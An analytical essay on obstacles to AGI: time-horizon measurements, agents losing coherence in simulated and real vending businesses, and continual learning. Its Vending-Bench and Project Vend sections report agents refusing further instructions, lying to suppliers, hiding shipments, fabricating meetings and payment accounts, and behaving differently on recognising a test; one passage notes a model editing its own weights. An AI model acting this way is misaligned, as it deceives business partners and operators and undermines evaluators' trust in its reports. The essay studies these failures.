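Even this doesn't account for Opus 4.5. On a Weibull curve, the 80% horizon is 0.32^(1/k) times the 50% horizon, so a k of 0.6 puts the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes. Ord was puzzled too, and thought the data for any single model might be too noisy.

### Some tasks are harder than others

Such a gap can also arise if the failure rate stays constant within each task but differs between tasks. If 30% of tasks had a half-life of 21 minutes for Opus 4.5 and the other 70% had a half-life of ten hours, its success rate would be about 80% on 27-minute tasks and 50% on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, matching METR's curve. At the longer length, the model would fail nearly all the hard tasks, so its successes would come from the easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

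Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's success curve can't distinguish between the two explanations. When a model's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the curve is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

Repeated runs of the same task help show whether an agent fails at random or consistently fails particular tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of all four-hour tasks. If each attempt were a coin toss, two runs of the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always solved half of the tasks and never solved the others, both runs would succeed half the time. METR's data lie between these extremes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and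 had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao used this to estimate how the failure rate changes during a task and found no evidence in the main analyses that it falls. For the five strongest models on the original suite, including Opus 4.5, the estimates suggest that it rises, as it would if errors compounded. But on the larger suite, that result disappears for tasks that METR timed people doing. The estimates also assume that a four-hour task is like the first four hours of an eight-hour one, which can't be checked with METR's data because each task has only one length. A better experiment would give agents the same task cut off at several points.

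So the gap between 93 and 27 minutes comes at least partly from differences between the tasks, which weakens the argument from small errors. An agent that fails the same task on every run probably lacks something the task needs, rather than being unlucky each time, and a lower error rate per step might not fix that.

### A threshold or a disqualifier?

Sixteen hours is about 29,000 times GPT-2's two seconds, or nearly 15 doublings. That record makes it hard to argue that language models are the wrong kind of system for long work. A critic would need evidence that the growth will stop at some task length that people can manage. Pointing out that no agent is perfectly reliable isn't enough, because human workers such as accountants make mistakes too.

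People also fail long tasks often. In the two suites that held METR's longer tasks, skilled professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. Their success fell more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, which would imply 25% at 3 hours, 6% at 6 hours and 0.4% at 12 hours. Their actual success rate at 12 hours was still above 20%. (Ord gives 12.5% and 6.25% for the last two predictions, but a constant failure rate would square the success rate with each doubling of length, not halve it.) People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or the slower decline may just come from mixing strong professionals with weaker ones, as the models' results mix easy and hard tasks.

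A short horizon can still keep a model out of a tier today, but only because the model hasn't reached a threshold, which the tier's definition has to specify. Kwa and colleagues observe that an AGI able to do everything experts can, at some stated success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate, so no finite horizon would meet that definition. They also discuss a more usable standard from the researcher Richard Ngo, a "1-month AGI" that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month, or 167 working hours, for the task. One of the three horizon readings for GPT-5.6 Sol is longer than that, and another is about 7% of it. Even the longest would cover only software and research tasks, and only at a 50% success rate.

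A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks, so a tier modelled on OpenAI's "highly autonomous" systems would need a higher one. But METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short. Estimates of it vary widely. For Claude Opus 4.5, assuming a constant failure rate gives about 4 minutes, while extending METR's curve through its 50% and 80% horizons gives about 7 seconds. Nobody can yet test whether a system meets a 99% requirement, but an 80% requirement could at least use the figures METR already publishes.

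The tier's definition would also have to specify whose time counts. When METR tested models on tasks from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers did. One task, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the models failed it in all 30 runs. That is a failure on a trivial task if we use the maintainer's time, but about what the models' time horizons predict if we use the contractor's. Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

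The kind of work matters at least as much. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay on Ramez Naam's website, uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the 80% horizon on real work there grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest.

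METR has started to test work of this kind, and published its latest results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. However, it also reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Small errors adding up probably don't explain this result. The models may lack the judgement to tell a useful evaluation from a useless one, and if so, a longer time horizon on tasks that a computer can score wouldn't show that they had gained it.

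## Loss of coherence in long-running agents

Poor judgement is one weakness that a longer time horizon might not fix. Critics suspect another, that an agent loses coherence if it runs for long enough. It stops pursuing its goal, or keeps acting on a belief that the messages it receives contradict. Researchers call a gradual slide from the assigned goal to a different one goal drift. An agent can notice and repair an ordinary mistake, such as ordering too much stock, but an agent that has lost coherence no longer tries to repair its mistakes.

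### A simulated vending business

Long tasks are usually also hard, so it's difficult to tell whether length or difficulty makes an agent fail. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, tried to separate the two in *Vending-Bench* (2025). They had agents run a simulated vending machine, a job that is easy at every step but goes on for a long time.

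The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, and directs a second agent that fills the machine, sets prices and collects the cash. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies. A formula sets how much customers buy based on the price, the weather and the day of the week. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, but it can save notes and look them up. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale prices.

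Each model had five runs. One person, who knew nothing about the task beforehand, played once for five hours.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more on average than the human player, but in one run it sold nothing. In its best run it tracked each product's stock and average daily sales, and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the human player never noticed.

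The human baseline is limited to one person's single run of 67 simulated days. Sonnet on average kept selling until day 102, so we don't know whether the person would have stayed steady for as long. The person said they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played. That's plausible, but one run can't confirm it.

Most of the failed runs began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had already arrived. They came later in the day, so the second agent reported that there was nothing to put in the machine, a problem that waiting a few hours would have solved.

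The agents then failed in different ways. Sonnet declared the business closed, saw that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. It then refused every instruction to continue, and the run ended almost 700 messages later. For about 1,300 messages, o3-mini described its tool calls in words instead of making them. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily legal threats, with a deadline that shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. In another run, Sonnet blamed its poor sales on where the machine was and started looking into permits for a new location, which is a small case of goal drift.

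The first error in these runs was an ordinary mistaken belief. The agents became incoherent when they used that belief to explain each new piece of evidence, so nothing they read could correct it. Agents rarely recovered, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did after giving up. Hundreds of messages later, it noticed the date on an email, tried again to restock, and made some sales.

### Does a full context window cause it?

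Backlund and Petersson concluded that a growing input can't by itself explain the agents' failures. They compared the day on which each model's memory filled up with the day on which it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.167.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on nine pairs of averages, one for each model, and one pair makes it low. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and didn't fill its memory until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even a correlation that high wouldn't show that full memory causes failure, since a model that does less each day takes more days both to fill its memory and to stop selling.

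The order of events is better evidence against the idea that models fail because they run out of memory. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling on day 8 on average, long before its memory filled on day 32, and Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token memory than with a 10,000-token one. Forgetting could still be a cause of the later failures, because once the memory is full, each new message pushes out an old one, and Sonnet never reread the long daily summaries it wrote for itself.

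### The newest results

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a full simulated year and scores the agent on its bank balance at the end. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. These are average balances as of September 2026, over five or six runs, including the three models added in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

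| Model | Average balance after a year | Multiple of the $500 start |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 |

Andon Labs reports that the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. In the 2025 test, every model's tool use dropped sharply after about 120 days. Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1, which came second on the AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge, made less than half as much as Opus 5.

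Astra still earns only about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could bring in, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The estimate does not come from a person's run. An agent can work steadily all year and still miss most of the possible earnings because it pays too much for soda.

The faults that Andon Labs describes in the September models are mostly dishonesty. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those amounts. Grok 4.7 recorded in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Such lies are evidence against a loss of coherence, since lying profitably requires a fair grasp of the situation.

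In November the weakness took another form. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item whose headline ranks the model twelfth, Claude Fable 5.2 realised it was in a test and recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also traded timidly, placing orders too small to get wholesale prices. The agent let one partly correct suspicion govern how it ran the business.

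A final balance can't distinguish this from a model that has forgotten what it was doing, so *Vending-Bench* needed transcripts to tell them apart. *AutoVend* (2026), a vending benchmark from October, also measures how agents run individual sites and how their performance changes over time, because final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

### A real shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. They nicknamed the shopkeeper Claudius and called the experiment Project Vend. People did the physical work, and Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

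The shop lost money, mostly through ordinary mistakes. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. One failure was closer to a loss of coherence. After an employee pointed out that almost all the customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but went back to offering them within days.

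On 31 March Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed the date and wrote notes about a meeting that never happened, where it had supposedly been told that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After that it returned to normal. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this or exactly how Claudius recovered.

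Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the second phase went much better and that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. But Anthropic had changed many things at once. It replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added customer records, a web browser, reminders, and a display of what each item had cost. It also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic ranks such procedures among the most effective changes, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the newer models.

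One way to separate the effect of the model from that of the procedures would be to run four shops, with the old and the new model each working under the old and the new procedures. Vending-Bench 2 covers part of this by giving every model the same job. Grok's rise from $35 to $10,537 on it suggests that better models can produce large gains by themselves, at least in a simulation. No comparable test isolates the effect of the procedures.

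Extra structure doesn't always help. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. On some nights the two agents drifted into long exchanges about "eternal transcendence", which Anthropic eventually stopped with firmer instructions. Anthropic attributed the weak management to Cash running on the same underlying model as Claudius and sharing many of its blind spots.

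Other failures in the second phase came from gullibility. The agents nearly agreed to a contract for onions that a 1958 US law forbids, and Claudius offered an employee a security job at less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both versions of the shop. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that an agent there, which had another agent as its chief executive, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business. Customers at the newspaper were trying to trick the agent, so the result is better evidence about manipulation than about coherence.

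Andon Labs has since moved on to real businesses that the AIs think up themselves. One business in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Many new businesses run by people also start with few sales and a loss, so it is hard to draw a conclusion from this one.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Anecdotes about blazers and the FBI suggest that agents fail erratically, but they don't measure how erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same question or set them the same task at least 30 times, and split the error into two parts:

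error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as in a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy. Variance is the random part, as in a scale that gives a different reading each time you step on it. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It ranges from 0, when the model always errs in the same way, to 1, when its errors have no consistent direction.

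On this measure, a high random share of error doesn't by itself mean that an agent is bad at a task. Suppose an agent's code passes a certain test on 70% of attempts, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average squared distance from a perfect score is 0.30. The average score is 0.7, which is 0.3 short of perfect, so the consistent part of the error is 0.3², or 0.09. The random part is the other 0.21, which is 70% of the error. For a single pass-or-fail test, the random share always equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves to 90% has a random share of 90%, though it fails only a third as often.

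Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The random share of the models' errors rose as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared the longer and shorter halves of the attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had a much higher random share, although the two halves were about equally accurate.

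Larger models made fewer errors overall. Among the Qwen3 models, the random share of errors fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a procedure that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their random error (variance). The researchers take this to mean that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it steadily over many steps.

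Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of an agent's error. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts averaged, and bias didn't change. But averaging can't undo an action already taken, such as an agent's email to the FBI. Hägele and colleagues make the same point, noting that actions in the world are often irreversible.

In a survey, one group of people ranked AI models, well-known humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group considered an entity, the less coherent the second group tended to consider it. The survey only recorded impressions, but it suggests that incoherence isn't unique to machines.

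The paper doesn't establish why the random share grows, and its tasks are far shorter than a year of trading. It also measures differences between attempts, which isn't quite the same as becoming incoherent within one. The Vending-Bench failures combined the two kinds of error, as several models consistently made the same mistake about delivery times and then reacted to it unpredictably.

### Unreliable, or not general?

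An agent that runs the business well once has the abilities the business requires, even if it calls in the FBI the next time. Luck is a poor explanation for Sonnet's best run, in which it was still placing sensible orders after more than 1,400 messages. Variation between runs is therefore weak evidence against general ability, if that means the range of things a system can do. It matters much more under the definition in OpenAI's charter, which includes "highly autonomous", because a shop owner gets one run, not the average of five. Even by that standard, the weakness is a matter of degree, and it has shrunk. Andon Labs reports a spread of $1,074 in Astra's results, about 7% of its average, while the worst of Sonnet's five runs in 2025 ended with about a fifth of Sonnet's average.

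People rarely run anything for a year without notes, colleagues or a manager. The human player in Vending-Bench wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Anthropic concluded from the second phase of Project Vend that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures and checklists give employees an institutional memory. It would be unfair to disqualify an agent for needing the same support. But the support has to come from something with different weaknesses. Averaging and supervision can remove errors that vary, but not errors that the supervisor shares, and Seymour Cash, the AI manager in Project Vend, shared many of the errors of the agent it supervised.

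A fair comparison would have several people run the simulated business for a whole year, half of them without notes. They would probably forget orders and repeat mistakes, and a few might quit. If they broke down as often and as strangely as the agents of 2025, we could blame the working conditions. If they earned less but didn't break down that way, those agents lacked a steadiness that ordinary people have. I think the second result is more likely, but it would count against Claude 3.5 Sonnet much more than against Astra, which has kept going for the full simulated year.

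## Memory that does not persist

Without notes, a person running the simulated vending business would forget some orders but still know the next day that they had a business, while a language model starting a new session would not know even that. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition "amnesia", and their test gave GPT-5 no points for long-term storage.

### Why nothing carries over

The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* calls both of a model's memory stores superhuman. The weights hold everything the model learned in training, and the context window can hold hundreds of pages. But nothing moves from the window into the weights, so when a session ends, the model loses whatever it picked up.

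Training the model every night on the day's events could make its memory last, but it can also erase old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights can illustrate this. It multiplies each of its two inputs by its own weight and adds the results. Its first task is to output 2 when both inputs are 1. Training starts with both weights at 0 and raises them together until each is 1, which gives 1 + 1 = 2. Its second task is to output 0 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Only the first weight affects that output, so training lowers it to 0 and leaves the other at 1. The network now does the second task perfectly, but on the first it outputs 1 instead of 2.

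Weights of 0 and 2 would handle both tasks, and training on both together would produce them. So developers can prevent forgetting by mixing old material with the new. But a language model's old material is an enormous body of text, and retraining on much of it every night to learn from one day's work would be very expensive.

*When Memories Get Good*, another forum essay, adds that a day's work contains very little useful training data. Attempts to update a model while it is in use usually cause forgetting or produce only tiny changes. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that each update also needs new evaluations and safety tests. Developers therefore update deployed models rarely, if at all.

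### Three abilities called memory

A new bookkeeper has to hold figures in mind while she adds them up, remember next week what a client told her today, and get faster and more accurate over her first year. People call all of these memory, but a system can have one without the others.

Language models hold facts in mind well, at least in text. GPT-5 earned full marks on the written part of Hendrycks and colleagues' working memory test and lost points only on sounds and images. Whether a model can recall last week's conversation depends on what the harness has kept. Getting better with practice is continual learning, which means acquiring lasting knowledge or skill from experience after training. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks the word "continual" is redundant because "all learning is continual," as he says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How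 to Start It Again*.

Hendrycks and colleagues' storage test mostly measures recall. In the sample questions, a system has to remember a grocery list, the name of someone it met yesterday, or the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. The question closest to testing practice is a request to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week, which only requires remembering a rule and following it. A system with a complete, searchable diary could plausibly pass most of the test without getting better at anything, while one that improved every week but kept no diary might do badly.

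### The case that this disqualifies

Hendrycks and colleagues consider the lack of long-term memory storage perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI, because without it a model has to relearn its situation in every session. They call two workarounds "capability contortions" that can mislead people about how close AGI is.

One workaround is to put everything into a very long context window. Critics object that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. The objection about expense has some support, because the amount of reading grows faster than the number of steps. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each step and rereads its whole history every time has read about 5 million tokens after 100 steps and about 500 million, a hundred times as many, after 1,000. Engineers can avoid some of this rereading by saving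 intermediate results.

The other workaround is search. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that search supplies facts, but say it hides the system's lack of a continually updated memory of its own experience.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his show. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which impressed him, but they did not improve. His human editors became extremely good by noticing small things and working out what his audience liked. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements, and less because of their raw intelligence.

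Patel compares this lack of lasting memory to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, makes a mistake and goes home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and a new student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argues that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. He guessed that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

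Sangjun Park (2026), of the University of Texas at Austin, argues from neuroscience in *Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* that AGI needs an artificial version of human explicit memory. This memory for facts and events depends on a part of the brain called the hippocampus and can store something after a single experience. People also have an implicit memory for skills and habits, which builds up slowly through repetition and error. Park thinks that language models have only the implicit kind, because training changes their weights gradually, over many examples, to reduce errors, much as practice forms a habit. He concludes that AGI needs the explicit kind too because planning, reasoning and knowing what one knows depend on it in people.

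He lists eight properties that such a memory should have and describes most of them mathematically. The memory turns each experience into a code, S, in which only a few entries are active. A table, A, records which entries have been active together. Recall from a partial cue then works like this:

S_retrieved = σ(A · S_partial)

If "summer", "beach" and "waves" occur together once, the memory strengthens the links between them in A. When a later cue contains only "summer", multiplying it by A brings back "beach" and "waves", and σ keeps only the strongest associations.

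Park's argument is weakest where it moves from people to machines. The hippocampus supports planning in people, but this doesn't show that planning requires something like it. GPT-5 did well at mathematics and reasoning with no lasting memory. Park answers that models take implicit learning much further than any human can, because they read more than a person could in a lifetime and learn by a more powerful method than the brain's. That may be true, but he could explain any success the same way, which leaves little that could count against his view. He recognises the problem and proposes that developers train a model on addition and the definition of multiplication, leave out all multiplication problems, and test whether it can multiply.

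A searchable file also has several of the properties on Park's list, at least roughly. It stores a record at once, without needing an error to correct, and a search for a few words retrieves the whole record.

### Remedies that leave the weights alone

Longer context windows help within a session. Patel noticed that when he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and explained why, its suggestions became good after about four paragraphs. The model lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended. A model may also fail to find what it needs in a longer window, which *Sleeping Machines*, an engineer's account of about 20 agents, compares to a bigger attic where things still get lost.

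With retrieval, the harness keeps documents outside the window, searches them for passages relevant to the current task, and copies the best matches into the window. *Learning on the Job* used a system like this, with about 700 policy documents, as its baseline. Such a system has access to a lot of information, but the documents don't change as it works, so it keeps making the same mistakes.

The paper then let the agent write its own notes. After each task, the system turned the feedback into a short lesson, stored it, and retrieved it when it seemed relevant to a later task. In one version, the agent also received the verified solution after each failure. With the stronger of the two models tested, these corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7% without changing the weights. The notes also worked when a different model used them, whereas people can't transfer their experience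 to each other this way.

This is good evidence that a model with fixed weights can learn from being corrected, as new employees do. But the agent still failed about six times in ten, and the result doesn't show that it would keep improving for a year.

Notes can also cause problems. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) considers a coding agent that learns a rule while repairing one kind of bug. If all its notes go into one shared memory, the rule can turn up in the instructions for a different kind of bug, where it doesn't belong. The agent may then get worse at repairing that second kind of bug, even though the skill is still in the weights, so something like catastrophic forgetting can happen without retraining.

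Compacting a session into a summary also loses information. Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would often undo an improvement he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. This is one user's experience from mid-2025, and newer harnesses may do better.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) offers a way to find out where a memory fails. A lesson has to pass four gates: the system must preserve it, find it again, use it, and do better as a result. Patel's improvement failed at the first. The losses multiply, so if four lessons in five got through each gate, only about 41% would get through all of them. The paper also proposes running the same agent twice, once with its accumulated memory and once with the memory wiped:

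ΔP_t = P_t(memory kept) − P_t(memory reset)

P_t is the agent's performance at time t. If ΔP_t is zero, the memory stores records without improving the agent's performance. If ΔP_t keeps growing, the agent is getting better through experience, wherever that experience is stored. This is a much better test of continual learning than whether the weights changed.

Patel's saxophone students start with no skill, and playing the saxophone is a physical skill that nobody can put fully into words. A language model at a new job is often more like an experienced saxophonist joining a band, who can learn a lot from a page of notes about the arrangements. For this reason, *When Memories Get Good* proposes that long windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work as on-the-job learning. Notes should help most where the model already has the skill and only needs to know how this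 employer wants things done, and least where the job needs a skill that was missing from training or a taste that nobody can describe. Nobody has measured how much ordinary work is of each kind.

### Changing the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a long-term memory might take the form of a small trainable module. The best-known design is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Instead of changing a large table of weights, W, engineers freeze it and add the product of two thin tables, A and B (this A has nothing to do with Park's):

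W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, together they contain 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Training B and A takes little compute, and removing them restores the original model. But if someone retrains the same module every day, later training can still erase what it learned earlier in the week.

Retraining can add facts to a model. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented elections, disasters and football results set between 2030 and 2035, so that no model could already know about them. Their method, Synapse, uses one language model to write news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers about these events, and trains another model on them. Inc. Russia reports that after this training, Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly, against 54% with one of the best earlier methods. It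 did worse on exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, for which a simple database search still worked better. The researchers have not tested Synapse on a continuing stream of real news.

A start-up called Trajectory sells retraining based on feedback from use. It connects to its customers' software, collects data on how well an open model performs, and retrains the model automatically. One customer, Harvey, uses it to teach models the finer points of contract analysis. Inc. Russia also reports that Trajectory's founders insist on human control of the process, but gives no figures for how much the models improve.

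In a November 2026 preprint, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities gave an open model access to its own 27 billion weights, some graded maths problems and a programming workspace, but switched off the usual training tools. The model could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model submitted three edits in the eight reported sessions under the main procedure. The best raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

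Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate across sessions. The result is interesting as engineering but weak evidence of continual learning, since a bookkeeper who returned to her first-day ability every morning would not be learning the job.

Two weeks earlier, researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by editing 0.016% of its weights. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in the Hindustan Times article *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* that Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on accounts of earlier human experiments. The models it edited were also thousands of times smaller than Astra.

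Notes and weight changes can work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two in agents that keep adapting after release. It suggests that further training on tasks with checkable answers can improve an agent's use of the experience it has kept, the third of the four gates.

### Whether any leading model does this

As of late November 2026, no leading developer appears to have released a model whose weights keep learning from use. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still treated such models as yet to come, and repeated the claim that AI can't do whole jobs as well as people by passing text files between sessions.

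Besides forgetting, cost and safety make it hard to let a model keep learning from its users. A provider runs a model efficiently by answering thousands of requests at once with the same weights. Patel roughly estimates more than 2,400 at a time for DeepSeek V3. If a user had private weights, their requests couldn't be combined with other people's, and the same work might need over a hundred times as much computing. Small modules could avoid much of this cost. Developers also mostly check a model's safety before release and assume that it will stay the same. If it learned from its users every day, some of them could teach it something malicious.

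People who know the technology well disagree about how long this will take. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the gap is serious, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that it is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, and the year is nearly over. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, replied that his date was the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research itself.

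Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, noted that AI companies were spending heavily to train models in advance in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this would make little sense if a system that learned like a person were close. But the companies may only want something to sell in the meantime.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in a comment on Patel's June post. He thought that the models of the time failed at most useful tasks for other reasons, such as confusion or poor handling of tools. Later results support him. METR's 50% time horizon was under two hours for the best model it had measured when Patel wrote, and it reached at least 16 hours within a year, though the models' weights were still fixed. Greenblatt also thought that people learn at work by noticing when something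 went well or badly and adjusting, and that models could do the same. He thought models were worse at judging their own work and needed more examples, but he saw these as differences of degree.

### Does a notebook count?

GPT-5's zero for storage depends on not counting anything outside the model as its memory, a rule that is hard to apply consistently. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that lets it write out its reasoning before it answers, which also uses a strength to cover for a weakness. It isn't obvious why a written diary shouldn't count towards memory if written steps count towards reasoning.

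Critics could answer that written reasoning works but notes break down over weeks. That may be right, but their objection would then be that notes don't work well enough, which researchers can check by comparing agents with and without them. Expense is not a good objection either, since training a model is also enormously expensive. A tester who allowed notes would probably give a current system partial marks, so it would still not be AGI under a rule that requires full marks.

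Henry Molaison, known in the research literature as H.M., was the most famous person with amnesia. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. For the rest of his life, Molaison formed almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. Yet Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that his IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. If Molaison was still generally intelligent, an inability to form new lasting memories can't by itself rule out general intelligence.

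The IQ test didn't measure what he had lost, though. On a separate memory test, where 100 is average, he scored 67. He also needed other people to look after him. At a rehabilitation centre he mounted cigarette lighters on cardboard, and after six months he couldn't describe the job. So he is a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires lasting memory, but not to the claim that a person needs it to do most jobs. A definition based on autonomous work, like the one in OpenAI's charter, could exclude him without inconsistency.

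Molaison also had 27 years to learn before his operation. Defenders of language models can argue that training gives a model an earlier period of learning too, from far more text than a person reads. Children are a harder case for them. Park cites a 1997 study by Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues of three young people whose hippocampus had been damaged at birth or in childhood. They couldn't reliably remember the events of a day, but they went to ordinary schools and learned to speak, read and write, and they learned a normal range of facts. They became intelligent without a long healthy past, but they kept learning after the injury, which a model with fixed weights can't do without notes.

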